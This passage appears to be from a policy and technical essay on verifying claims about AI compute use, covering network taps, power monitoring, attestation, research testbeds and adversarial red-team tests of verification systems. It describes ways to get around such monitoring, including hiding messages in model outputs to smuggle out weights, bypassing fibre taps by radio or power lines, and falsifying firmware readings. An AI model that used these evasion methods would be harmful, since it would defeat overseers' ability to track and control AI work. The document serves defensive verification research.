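Amodo has also built a prototype that limits how fast a tray of chips can communicate, as Scher and Thiergart proposed. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which such limits distinguished training from inference. A limit is simpler than a tap because nobody has to interpret the traffic, but it only prevents certain kinds of work and doesn't record the rest.

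### Why inference is easier to check than training

DiFR tests a model's answers, so Amodo's pilot mainly tests claims about inference, which is where Cankaya recommends starting. A few hundred chips can run a large model on their own, so the verifier can tap each group's link to the outside. Much of the important traffic on that link is text, which the prover can feasibly store. To make exact re-runs possible, the prover also has to record the type of chip, the weights, the software, how it divided the model among the chips, and the batch size (the number of requests the chips process together). Only the batch size changes from moment to moment.

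Taps could therefore provide good evidence for an "inference only" claim. They may even help detect reinforcement learning, which tends to look like inference in power sensor data. Chips that generate answers for training periodically need updated weights, which would have to pass through the tap unless the chips doing the updates were in the same group.

Ordinary training can occupy a whole cluster, so a tap around the cluster would record the data going in and the finished model coming out, but none of the training in between. Taps inside the cluster would face the storage problem, and a sampled set of corrections means little on its own. The prover would have to label each transfer with its job, layer and training step so that the trusted cluster could repeat that part of the calculation.

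Even then, the verifier would need to show that the traffic came from the declared code and nothing else. Baker and colleagues call this "an unsolved problem". They suggest either predicting what traffic the declared code should produce or working backwards from the traffic to the code. Until one of these works, taps on a training cluster can catch particular lies but can't verify the whole run.

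Training across several data centres is harder still to verify. The links between sites carry enormous amounts of data over distances too long for guards to watch every metre of cable. The verifier could treat each site separately and sample the traffic between them, but that would depend on solving the same matching problem, which is still unsolved.

### Ways around the taps

The most serious leak that Cankaya and colleagues identify is in the model's own answers. If re-runs allow for small numerical differences, the prover can choose some words to carry a hidden message. They estimate this leak at 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, it would total 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out the largest K2-Horizon model in under two days. This worst case assumes that every chip is answering questions and the prover controls all the answers. Requiring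 re-runs to match exactly would remove most of the leak. Faking hardware failures would let the prover send only about 1,000 bits a day.

The gateway also doesn't stop hidden instructions from coming in, because users' questions can contain almost anything. A secret model could be useful without leaving the building if it stayed on the monitored chips and sent out short answers, so the verifier has to combine taps with compute accounting.

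Data could also bypass the fibre. The fastest routes are radio signals and power cables, and Cankaya would use jamming and electrical filters against them. The aim is to keep hidden communication below about a kilobit a second, since stopping it completely isn't realistic. At that rate, sending out the K2-Horizon model would take 192 years. Such defences exist for rooms that hold state secrets, but manufacturers assemble and test many of the parts by hand, and nobody has adapted the defences for mass installation in data centres.

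Encryption is usually not a problem, because the prover holds the keys and can hand them to the trusted cluster later. In a trusted execution environment, however, the hardware hides the keys even from the prover, so the traffic may stay unreadable. A verifier may therefore have to choose between using taps and allowing training in such an environment. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes recording hashes of the encrypted traffic, then asking the prover to show that a randomly chosen output could have been predicted by running permitted work on the recorded inputs. The better the prediction, the less room the output has for a hidden message.

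### Installation and the fear of leaks

Baker and colleagues think small margins of error may require a tap or sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. Tapping at the edge would take far fewer. Either way, engineers still have to work out how to install the devices securely and how to power them, since a power cable could carry hidden signals.

The prover also has reasons to hesitate, because it would have to let a rival's equipment into its data centre and keep users' conversations for as long as the verifier might ask about them. Privacy law in some places may not allow it to keep them that long.

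Even the hashes can reveal the model's answers. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and look up every word of every answer. Longer passages are safer because each added token multiplies the number of possibilities. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could try 5.2×10²⁰ combinations in a month, enough to guess passages of up to six tokens if about 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each point. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each wrapper, or hashing around 100 packets together.

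## Which tests need which access to hardware

Most tests of these methods have used either a few chips or a simulation. Cankaya and colleagues ran their gateway only in software, and Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power data for their facility meter. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead of repeatable arithmetic on eight chips, although they want to verify runs that use thousands. Few independent researchers can get time on the machines these tests need, and even fewer have permission to test attacks on them.

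### Why outsiders need access

The argument for giving outsiders access goes like this:

1. A verification method deserves trust only if capable people have tried to defeat it and failed.
2. They have to try on real equipment, because attacks and error rates depend on details that no data sheet gives.
3. Most of that equipment belongs to the companies whose claims the method would check.
4. Independent researchers therefore need access to machines they don't control.

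The field's short history supports the demand for testing by attack. Researchers forged records that passed the original proof-of-learning test, and Su and colleagues got an altered training run past the memorisation test. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier did badly at first against an attacker who could study it. Attacks aren't the only useful test, though. A mathematician can prove that a zero-knowledge protocol is sound, and an inspector can examine an optical splitter under a microscope. But the software that runs the protocol may still contain bugs, so somebody should attack the finished product.

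Methods differ in how much they depend on access to real hardware. The formula for sampling segments can be worked out on paper. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham had to measure an A100 to find out how much energy per operation varies, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues had to run eight linked H100s to discover that large messages could make results unrepeatable.

The claim about ownership is the weakest part of the argument, because anyone with enough money can buy a server and many cloud companies rent them by the hour, even though leading developers control huge numbers of chips. But cloud customers usually can't replace the firmware, open the case or monitor the network of a large training run. So outsiders need special access for only some tests.

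### Matching the test to the machine

| Mechanism | Least access that tests it | What the tester could not learn with less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording of claims, sampling rules, proof protocols | Paper analysis | No machine needed |
| Re-running segments, memorisation tests | A rented cloud machine | Whether forged records pass when honest results vary |
| Classifiers that use the chip's own readings | A rented cloud machine | How often disguised training escapes |
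| Attestation, performance counters | A whole server with firmware control | Whether the machine's owner can falsify the report |
| Memory wiping | A whole server with firmware control | Whether software beneath the operating system can save hidden data |
| Power probes on single chips | A server that may be opened and damaged | Whether added circuitry can hide training |
| Trusted execution environments, sealed enclosures | A server that may be opened and damaged | Whether someone with tools can get in |
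| Network taps, facility power meters, compute accounting | A networked cluster running real training | Whether a second run shows up beside a declared one |

Analysis on paper costs almost nothing and should come first. One team could write the rules of an agreement, perhaps starting from the EU's list of what counts towards a compute total, and another could look for a way to build a forbidden model without breaking them. The second team would probably find the exclusion for distillation within a day. Analysis on paper can also show, without a chip, that a prover could declare its finished model to be the random starting point.

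Researchers can test attacks on a training record using a rented machine. For example, one team could train a model with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens, falsify some segments of the record and ask another team to find them using a different type of chip. The training takes 1.2×10²⁰ FLOP, or about 83 hours on one H100 at 40% of peak speed, so the teams could afford to try dozens of forgeries. They could also test a classifier on the same machine by running disguised training and checking whether the classifier detects it. But they would have to assume that the chip's readings had not been tampered with. The machine's owner might be able to alter the readings, and a customer doesn't have the access needed to test this.

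To try this, the tester needs control of the server's firmware, which is spread over many parts. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* lists separate updates for the BIOS, which starts the machine, and for the management controller, a small computer that can restart the server and read its sensors. Each has its own root of trust, which also has firmware. Installing these updates requires the controller's password, which a cloud company has good reason to withhold from a customer because someone else will use the machine next.

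With the password, a tester playing the prover could install an old but validly signed version that has a known flaw. If the flaw let the tester lower a performance counter, the tester could then see whether the verifier's attestation check rejected the outdated version. For the memory wipe, the tester could hide a layer of software beneath the operating system and have it move some data to a neighbouring server just before the wipe. Cankaya knew of no demonstration that a network probe could detect the extra delay when the machine fetched data from its neighbour, but two servers and a cable would be enough to test this.

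Other tests require someone to handle the hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp recognised training by a dip in the current that an H200 drew. An obvious next step is to put capacitors, which store and release small amounts of charge, between their probe and the chip. The tester could then see how large the capacitors must be to smooth out the dip, and whether they would fit in the server.

Testing trusted execution environments requires more invasive physical access. A tester could insert a device between the processor and its memory, feed the processor old encrypted data in place of new, and check whether the machine still produced a valid attestation. MATS's *Lucid Computing*, which describes a research stream in a mentoring programme, includes among its topics what an adversary with physical access to a machine can achieve. Such experiments can ruin circuit boards, so the tester needs spares and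 the owner's permission to destroy the server.

Taps and facility meters are the hardest to test, because the evidence is traffic and power patterns from many servers at once. In a cluster of ten racks, researchers could train a declared model on nine and, in a randomly chosen half of the trials, secretly train another model on the tenth. The verifier would then use the tap records and power readings to identify which trials contained a second model. None of the three 2026 studies of disguised training tested this. The same trials would also show how closely a verifier could estimate utilisation.

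### What the hardware costs

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes access to advanced AI hardware as "a major bottleneck" in developing verification technology. It estimated in August 2026 that one leading-edge server may cost several hundred thousand dollars, and a full rack more than $3 million. An ideal cluster for building and testing prototypes might cost tens of millions.

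At $3 million a rack, $30 million would buy ten racks. If each held 72 chips, like the racks that trained Beam, the cluster would have 720 chips, about 12% as many as Beam's main training job used. Even one rack would have cost nearly three-quarters of the $4.1 million in FlexHEG research grants that Baker and colleagues reported for 2024.

Some tests can be done on cheaper hardware, but those that need the cluster cannot. A team testing whether tampering with a sealed enclosure leaves signs can put scrap boards inside it. A team that attacks attestation can practise on older chips, but it would have to repeat any successful attack on current ones because manufacturers change the security features between generations.

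### What public programmes provide

Governments already give researchers free time on AI chips. The American programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, began as a pilot in January 2024. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the pilot has supported over 800 research projects and has more than 25 private-sector partners. GovExec (2026) reported in September that the pilot had been due to expire in January 2026 and that NSF was making it permanent, with a new operations centre. NSF announced that one partner, the cloud company Voltage Park, had promised a million H100-hours. That would be 1,250 hours per project if divided equally among 800 projects, though other partners also contribute.

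Britain's AI Research Resource consists of two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge. Its Gateway route gives a project up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026), which closed in July, offered much larger grants on Isambard-AI. A project could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million chip-hours, from a total of about 8 million. The call covered priority areas such as fusion, medical research and AI for scientific discovery. Verification wasn't one of them, although an applicant might have presented it as the development of new software tools.

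The EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, offers several routes to compute. Its Fast Lane gives small companies and startups up to 50,000 chip-hours over at most three months, according to EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. A route for larger projects lasts up to a year. Scientific projects have their own route, which offers 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours over six months, according to IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPC JU supercomputers* (2025). A node is one server, so 90,000 node-hours on a machine with four chips per server would be 360,000 chip-hours.

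Compared with the training of a large model, most of these grants are tiny:

| Grant | Chip-hours | Share of Llama 3.1 405B's training | Share of DeepSeek-V3's main stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK Gateway | 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.4% |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | 50,000 | 0.16% | 1.9% |
| EuroHPC science route, maximum at four chips per server | 360,000 | 1.2% | 14% |
| Voltage Park's whole contribution to NAIRR | 1 million | 3.2% | 38% |
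| UK open access call, largest grant | 1.4 million | 4.5% | 53% |
| UK open access call, all grants together | 8 million | 26% | 300% |

The comparison is rough because the chips differ in speed. Still, none of these grants is large enough to repeat Meta's run, and all the compute in the British call would cover about a quarter of it.

### What users may do to the machines

Access rules often limit verification research more than the number of compute hours does. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* for Isambard-AI forbid users from trying to "breach/subvert its security" or reverse engineering the system's software, except where an open-source licence allows it. Users must also indemnify the university against third-party claims arising from their use of the machine. These rules are sensible for a supercomputer shared by hundreds of people, but under them a researcher with 1.4 million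 chip-hours could re-run training segments all year and still not be allowed to test whether the machine's owner could forge an attestation.

Computer scientists have separate testbeds that give them more freedom. Chameleon, an NSF-funded American testbed, offers bare-metal access, meaning the user gets the whole machine with no one else's software running underneath. Users can load their own operating system and change some BIOS settings, though this gives far less control than replacing a GPU's firmware. Chameleon's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the standard allocation as 20,000 units for six months. A server with four A100s or H100s uses 16 units an hour, so the allocation covers 5,000 chip-hours, and a project can ask for more. Reservations normally last up to seven days. Projects with purely commercial goals are ineligible, which would exclude a startup testing its own product.

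Chameleon has very few suitable machines. According to its announcement, only two of its bare-metal servers have H100s, with four in each. The eight 80-gigabyte chips have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, less than the 810 gigabytes needed for the weights of Llama 3.1 405B alone in a 16-bit format. The network is a worse limitation. Chameleon's *Accelerate Your Research with NVIDIA H100 GPUs on KVM@TACC* (2025) describes the same type of server as having one 25-gigabit Ethernet connection. Shared among four chips, that gives each about a sixty-fourth of the bandwidth that each of the K2 Team's chips had. During training across two such servers, the chips would spend much of their time waiting for data, and the traffic and power patterns would look little like those of a real cluster.

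Power data are also hard to get. CloudLab, another American testbed, gives users bare-metal control of almost 1,000 machines at three sites. Dakhama (2026) asked its staff for external power measurements in *Query regarding programmatic energy measurements and Intel RAPL availability*. They replied that no CloudLab cluster routinely collected any. They offered to query the servers' management controllers during the experiment, but warned that new readings might come only every few minutes. The facility meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated needs at least two readings a second. The staff also said that the default performance settings on some servers can block access to hardware counters, though not necessarily by design.

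Grid'5000, a French testbed, does much better. On some clusters in Lyon, Grenoble and Nancy, dedicated meters can take a reading every 20 milliseconds, according to Grid'5000's *Monitoring Using Kwollect*. Users have to request this rate in advance, because the default is a one-second average, which is too coarse for Kimpson and colleagues' method. Grid'5000 says users can also install a fully customised software stack. But the server with four H200s that it added in June (Grid'5000, 2026) is in Lille, which doesn't have the fast meters. The server's management controller reports power, but Grid'5000 warns that such readings are "quite unreliable".

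American national laboratories may have the best mix of machines. The US Department of Energy (DOE) describes AI testbeds at seven laboratories, ranging from single processors to systems with hundreds of servers. Some are open to outside researchers, others only through collaborations. In 2024 the testbeds of JLSE, a facility at Argonne National Laboratory, included two servers with four H100s each, both under restricted access. DOE already uses its testbeds to red-team AI models, and the laboratories are used to handling secrets. But outsiders may face restrictions on what they can publish. Some JLSE systems may require the researcher's institution to sign a non-disclosure agreement with the vendor, which could complicate publishing a flaw in the vendor's chip.

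All of these are remote services, so users have no routine way to clamp a probe around a cable or fit a splitter to a fibre.

### Lucid's cage in Sunnyvale

Lucid Computing's *Lab Access Program* describes a scheme in which researchers can visit a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, and install their own monitoring equipment. As of April 2026 the company had one cabinet in a locked cage, with room for instruments, an overhead tray for fibre and a connection to its own research systems. Access is free for qualified researchers, including graduate students, who agree to publish what they find.

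In the cage, a researcher could learn practical details that don't appear in papers. They could fit a tap to a fibre, then ask a colleague to bypass it during a maintenance visit and see whether the cameras and seals reveal the change. They might also find out how long installation takes and whether there is a convenient place to plug the tap in. This matters because Cankaya's design depends on guards and inspectors noticing one extra cable.

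The scheme promised no GPUs, although Lucid also operates the H100 racks that the government-funded red team is testing. It also lacked NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, and InfiniBand, a fast network that often links servers in training clusters. Lucid states that the cage is unsuitable for measuring the signatures of cluster-scale work. A tap installed there could pass every installation test, but researchers still wouldn't know whether its records can expose a hidden training run.

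### Does the field really need more chips?

Checking a training run can take far less compute than the training itself. Checking 300 of 10,000 segments of Llama 3.1 405B's training would take about 925,000 H100-hours, which fits within the largest British grant. Checking ten segments would give a 94% chance of exposing a developer that invented a quarter of its record. That would take about 31,000 hours, which fits within EuroHPC's Fast Lane. For DeepSeek-V3, ten segments would take under 2,700 hours. A grant that covers only 0.1% of a training run can therefore be enough for a respectable audit. The developer would still have to provide the transcript, and it is unlikely to put secret weights on a shared supercomputer, so for now these grants are more useful for testing the method on public models such as K2-Horizon.

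A check that takes little compute to run doesn't necessarily work. A laptop can verify some zero-knowledge proofs in a fraction of a second, but researchers need GPUs to measure how long the proofs take to produce.

Researchers have learned a lot from small machines. Gargiulo and Kulp used one H200, and Su and colleagues trained on a single consumer GPU, though they used ten types of chip to measure honest variation. Such experiments are most useful for demonstrating attacks. If somebody extracts a key from one server, every server with the same design is in doubt, without any need for a test on a cluster. It is harder to generalise from a successful defence. A detector that catches every disguise on one chip may fail when 10,000 chips produce overlapping patterns and thousands of false alarms. Scale can also help the verifier, since Choi and colleagues' memorisation test gave clearer results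 on larger models. Only a test on larger systems can show which effect dominates.

A shortage of people may be more serious than a shortage of chips. IFP counts "barely 50 people" working on technical AI verification worldwide, by what it calls optimistic measures. If they shared the hypothetical 720-chip cluster, each would have about 126,000 chip-hours a year, more than twice the maximum Fast Lane grant. The field could hardly use several such clusters at once. Some of the field's problems need no special access, and IFP suggests prizes for two of them: recognising workloads from recorded telemetry and speeding up cryptographic proofs.

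The field also has few agreed goals. IFP wants a proposed consortium to start by defining which properties of AI work it needs to verify and by when. That decision affects what hardware to buy, and anyone who spent $30 million before making it could easily buy the wrong cluster. Researchers checking an "inference only" claim can learn a lot from a few servers behind one fibre link, whereas those verifying training need many servers connected by a fast network.

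But waiting until the field has more people before buying hardware would be a mistake, because engineers learn to attack servers by attacking them, and most university departments cannot afford the machines. It probably makes sense to settle a few goals first, then buy individual servers that researchers may break, and build one shared cluster once prototypes are ready to run on it.

### Risks of giving access

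A tester who learns how to extract keys from a trusted execution environment has also learned how to read the secrets of companies that rely on it. Publishing the attack helps both honest engineers and cheats, and a flaw in the chip's circuits may be impossible to fix. Using public models and made-up data at least keeps trade secrets out of the experiment. An attack on a shared server could also expose the work of researchers who never agreed to take part.

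Dependence on donors is a less obvious problem. NAIRR's partners include Nvidia and OpenAI, according to GovExec. Nvidia makes most of the chips that a verification researcher would want to attack, and OpenAI makes some of the claims they would want to check. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* lists Nvidia, AMD and Intel among the partners in Britain's programme. IFP's proposed testbeds would also rely on hardware from AI companies and large cloud providers. Even if donors don't interfere, a team that hopes for another rack next year may choose a gentler test or delay an embarrassing result.

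Donors could reduce this pressure by giving the hardware outright and agreeing, before the tests begin, to have no say over publication. Public money should pay for at least some of the machines, particularly those that researchers will open and damage. But publicly funded access can also be interrupted. The British authorities reserve the right to pause projects on the AI Research Resource for urgent national needs, which might well include an AI emergency in which someone wanted a training claim checked quickly.

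## Running an adversarial test and reading its result

In an adversarial test, one team installs a verification system, and a red team plays a dishonest prover and tries to get a false claim past it. Even researchers who have a server and permission to break it can run a worthless test, for example by attacking only the parts most likely to hold. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an unusually detailed plan for an adversarial test. The 18-month project uses two servers with eight H100s each, owned by a government-funded research institute that runs clusters for domestic users.

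Lucid chose this work partly because of Amodo's Verification SitRep, a situation report that grades the engineering needed to check declared work by re-running it (re-execution). By Lucid's summary, the algorithms have made significant progress, but almost everything else needed to deploy them has not. Amodo rates four areas as not on track: security for the computers that do the re-runs, the reporting of results, assurance that network taps are properly installed, and physical security and audits. Red-teaming of re-execution had not started.

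### Choosing the claim

Lucid will test claims about where the chips are, how their owner uses them and which model they have loaded. Each claim needs different evidence, so it makes sense to start with one. A testable claim about use might be "in June, these sixteen chips ran only the jobs on the signed list". The red team wins if it runs an unlisted job on those chips and the system raises no alarm.

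Part of the adversarial test can be done before anyone buys equipment. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* presents a design for rival states and calls for red-teaming it on paper before red-teaming it in the lab. A flaw in the wording of the claim can be fixed at that stage without spending anything on equipment.

The choice of claim also affects which agreements will be possible later. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, sees growing interest in checking "inference only" claims first, and warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort there. Such checks could support a worldwide pause on training, but an agreement that allowed training up to a compute limit would need checks on the training itself, which are harder to build. If every testbed starts with the easier claim, a complete halt may be the only agreement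 governments can verify.

Engineers can't decide alone which claims to check. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* asks AI developers and governments which claims they most want to check, because some tools work for only one claim. Lucid has also asked for suggestions.

### Installing the equipment

In Lucid's design, a small control board in each server starts before the main processor. It checks the firmware, gives the server an identity and signs its power readings. Trusted execution environments attest the software and the loaded model. A programmable network card and a traffic-limiting device record how much data enters and leaves, without keeping the contents. Another computer, the assurance node, compares these records with a signed list of declared jobs. It then issues a receipt that includes a hash of the previous one, so a missing receipt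 can be detected.

If the red team secretly trains a model on one server overnight, the power reading rises while the job list shows an idle machine, and the assurance node should detect the mismatch. The red team could falsify the reading, or declare a permitted job that draws similar power, but then the network record might not match what it declared. Lucid relies on this overlap between records so that no single part has to be perfect.

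Two kinds of evidence support each other less than they appear to if both depend on the same part. Here the control board both attests to the server's identity and signs the power readings, so one flaw in the board could compromise both. A signature also shows only which device sent a reading. If an attacker has tampered with the sensor, the board will still sign the false reading.

Lucid will install all this on machines that are doing real work for the institute. Real use brings crashes, unusual jobs and maintenance visits, which can set off false alarms that would never occur on a quiet laboratory machine. But an institute with users to serve may be reluctant to allow attacks that could ruin a server.

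### Who plans the attacks

A builder usually tests for the failures it has already thought of, so Lucid will build and repair the system and the host institute will decide how to attack it. Lucid will not review the attack plan in advance. The plan covers firmware, attestation reports, power readings, hidden routes through the network, attempts to flood the system with data, side channels and physical tampering.

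Because the institute operates the cluster, the attackers have much the same access as a dishonest prover would. The institute may still be biased, however. It uses the same hardware for its own work, so it may not want a flaw made public before it can fix it. It also agreed to host the project and presumably hopes it will succeed.

A published result should state how many people attacked the system, how long they spent, and what budget and access they had. A week-long test by two people would give a company useful evidence about ordinary fraud, but it would give a government very little evidence about what a rival state could do if it bought the same equipment and practised for a year.

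### Reading a pass mark

The teams have to set the pass marks before the first attack, or the builder could look at the results and decide that they were good enough. Lucid has published four, each of which leaves something open:

| Lucid's target | What a reader still needs to know |
| --- | --- |
| Estimates of compute from power are within 10% of H100 benchmarks | Whether the error stays that small when someone is trying to increase it |
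| The system detects an unauthorised change in the GPUs' location | How many moves the red team tried |
| The system detects network traffic above approved limits | How much data can leave without reaching the limit |
| Lucid repairs every flaw rated high or critical | How hard the red team looked |

The 10% target sounds strict, but what it allows depends on the size of the site. The developer in the 20,000-chip example did 5.4×10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. If the estimate can be 10% too low, it could miss 5.4×10²⁴ FLOP of undeclared work, about half the EU threshold. At a site twice as large, it could miss more than the whole threshold:

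| Chips | Compute in 90 days | Work that a 10% error could hide | Largest error that keeps hidden work below 10²⁵ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 4.3×10²² | 4.3×10²¹ | Any |
| 20,000 | 5.4×10²⁵ | 5.4×10²⁴ | 18% |
| 40,000 | 1.1×10²⁶ | 1.1×10²⁵ | 9% |
| 100,000 | 2.7×10²⁶ | 2.7×10²⁵ | 3.7% |

If the verifier allows only half the limit at each known site, in case the prover also has a hidden site, 10% is slightly too much even for 20,000 chips.

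The source of the error also matters, because random errors partly cancel when a verifier adds up many chips. If each chip's estimate is typically off by 10%, independently of the others, the total for sixteen chips will typically be off by 2.5% and the total for 20,000 by 0.07%. A cheating prover would push every estimate in the same direction, so the errors would not cancel. The energy per operation can vary by a factor of two with the numbers being multiplied, so an estimator could pass every ordinary benchmark and still be badly wrong about a prover who picks numbers that take less energy to multiply. A more useful result would be the largest amount of undeclared work that the red team managed to hide.

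For the location target, the number of attempts matters. If the system catches all *n* attacks, the lowest detection rate that the result supports, with 95% confidence, is

0.05^(1/*n*)

Ten catches out of ten support only the claim that the catch rate is at least 74%, and thirty out of thirty raise that minimum to 90%. The 188 out of 188 that Kimpson reported raise it to 98%, but only for the one disguise used in those episodes, alternating training with permitted work.

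How strict the traffic target is depends entirely on the limit. If an attacker could send out one megabit a second while staying under the limit, they could extract the weights of the largest K2-Horizon model in 70 days, and the system would still have passed.

The repair target creates an odd incentive, because the builder passes if the red team finds no serious flaws. The usual scoring system for software flaws also gives lower scores to attacks that need physical access or an administrator's rights, since owners don't normally attack their own machines, but a dishonest prover has both kinds of access. Flaws that let an owner falsify a power reading could therefore be rated moderate, and Lucid could meet its target without fixing them.

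### Attacking, repairing and publishing

The test should begin with a period of honest work to measure how often the system raises false alarms. The red team can then mix attacks with more honest work, without telling the people who read the alarms which is which.

Kimpson's experiment shows why the attackers should look hardest for failures that raise no alarm. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording that the monitor learned from, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle, an error nobody could miss. If the recording instead includes forbidden training, there is no such alarm, and a red team that attacked only the finished monitor would never find this weakness.

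Once the red team has broken something, the builder repairs it and the red team tries again. The red team should repeat the old attack and also try others that it held back until after the repair, because Rahman and Tajdari's classifier learned to catch every disguise in its training and still missed many new ones. The report should give the results from before and after the repair separately. A system that failed eight attacks out of ten and then passed all ten after repairs probably has more flaws left to find than one that passed all ten at the first attempt.

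Lucid and the institute agree on the publication terms before testing starts, and negative results must be published too. An early test by Amodo shows why such results matter to anyone designing an inspection around a quick wipe. Cankaya had estimated that wiping the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and that wiping their drives would take hours. Amodo's wipe of one rack took about 24 hours and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

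Some results will describe flaws in equipment that thousands of other organisations use. A sensible rule would be to announce immediately that an attack succeeded, but to publish the method only after a fixed period in which the manufacturer can issue a repair. The period needs an end date because a manufacturer could otherwise prevent publication of the method by never finishing the repair.

Lucid also plans to publish its formats for job lists and receipts, its installation documents, the red team's methods and an open design for the whole system. Another laboratory could then repeat the test, or start from the same design and attack a different claim.

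### What sixteen chips cannot show about a hundred thousand

Lucid says the project's result will not be good enough for a treaty. It calls scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips an unsolved problem, and expects the hardest parts to be the number of devices in the data path and the need to ensure that each one is properly in place.

A site with 100,000 chips, at eight per server, has 12,500 servers. If one installation in 1,000 goes wrong, the site will have about a dozen faulty devices, but a test on two servers will almost certainly miss the problem. Someone trying to cheat needs to find only the faulty devices, and can sabotage a few more and blame the installers.

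Two servers exchange data over a handful of cables, but in a large cluster, traffic from many jobs passes through several layers of switches, and a job can move to other servers when one fails. A system that matches traffic to declared jobs on two servers may therefore lose track of them in a large cluster. Even a skilled red team can't test for this with sixteen chips.

A test this small would also produce too few rare faults to study. Two servers running without a break for 18 months would accumulate about 210,000 chip-hours. At the rates Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite for hardware silently producing a wrong number, there would be between two and 21 such faults in the whole project. A site with 100,000 chips would have as many in about two hours. If the parties based an allowance for faults on the small test, it could be several times too high or too low.

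False alarms are a worse problem. Even if the system watched each chip separately and raised no false alarm in the entire 18 months, the result would show with 95% confidence only that false alarms occur less than once in about 70,000 chip-hours. At 100,000 chips, that could still mean 34 false alarms a day. Inspectors might cope with that many if most have an obvious explanation, but they would have to find out at a larger site whether they can.

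The small test is still useful, because if the red team defeats the system on two servers, there is no reason to install it on 12,500. Lucid describes a successful pilot as one rung on a ladder, which seems about right.

### Who would provide larger testbeds

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reports 1,324 signatures. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. That request doesn't mention testbeds or access for outside researchers, and IFP points out that it is general enough to cover many policies.

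IFP's own proposals are much more specific. It wants an AI Verification Consortium, which industry would run jointly with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's main office for testing AI. Besides setting goals for the field, the consortium would give grants and organise several kinds of test:

| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would control access | What testers would get |
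| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared testbeds | AI and cloud companies, by giving hardware | The consortium | Servers they may alter and break |
| Simple prizes | Philanthropists, possibly with federal agencies | Nobody, as the prizes include no hardware | Money, if they solve a stated problem |
| Adversarial grand challenge | Companies give hardware; philanthropists may pay for the rest | Each team, for its own cluster | A small cluster and a research budget |
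| Verifiable data centre | Probably the consortium's members | Probably the consortium | A complete system to attack |

In the grand challenge, the most interesting of these, each team would run real AI work on a cluster that draws less than a megawatt. A megawatt would supply the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s, about 30 times Lucid's testbed, at the ratio of power to computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's Horinger site. The teams would make mock agreements about what they may do with their chips, and one set of prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without getting caught or proved that another team had broken one. Several teams would be attacking at once, but they would have a reason to keep their best tricks for the next round, so the rules should make them publish those tricks after each round.

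Simple prizes would be the quickest to launch, since funders pay only for a solution and don't have to choose between teams beforehand. They suit problems with a clear score. But a prize for recognising training in recorded data can't reward anyone for tampering with the sensor that made the recording.

IFP would build the verifiable data centre to find out whether the parts work together at a reasonable cost, and expects to need several pilots. It wants intelligence agency specialists among the attackers. They would come closer than most university teams to the skill of a hostile state, though they may not be free to publish what they find.

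IFP also proposes research programmes at the NSF and at DARPA, the American military's research agency. These would spread the risk across several funders and give researchers the consortium had turned down somewhere else to apply.

The consortium's weak point is that the companies whose claims it would check would help run it. Excluding them would be foolish, because they own the machines and know which claims are worth checking, but they could steer the consortium towards claims they expect to pass. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording of the July letter. That was not improper, but it shows how early a company can influence what everyone else discusses.

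CAISI could counter some of this by choosing the claims itself after hearing from the companies, and by appointing red teams whose pay doesn't depend on the result. That would make the test independent enough for an American regulator, but a Chinese verifier would regard CAISI as part of the other side and want its own people on the red teams.

IFP's plan, published in August, is a set of recommendations, but Lucid's testbed is under way and AI companies have begun some research of their own. In November, Anthropic published FlashProve, a system for proving which model gave an answer, developed with researchers at EPFL in Switzerland, MIT and elsewhere. Anthropic thinks such proofs could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. FlashProve is useful engineering, but a company's project with invited partners doesn't replace a red team that the company can't overrule.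 In December, David (in Somerville), who disclaims any expertise, wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that verification tools were still not ready to deploy. He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

### Testing with a rival

If the US and China are ever to rely on the same equipment, each will want to attack it. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with nuclear tests. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but it didn't come into force at the time, partly because Washington doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American scientists used their own instruments to measure an explosion at the Soviet test site, and Soviet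 scientists did the same in Nevada. The two governments agreed on detailed verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

The experiment showed that each side could operate its equipment at the other's most sensitive sites, and it gave both sides measurements to debate. It didn't test whether either side could detect cheating, because both governments had announced their explosions. An AI version could test this at little risk. Each country could run a public model such as K2-Horizon on its own cluster and add a secret job on some days, while visitors from the other country tried to identify those days with their own instruments.

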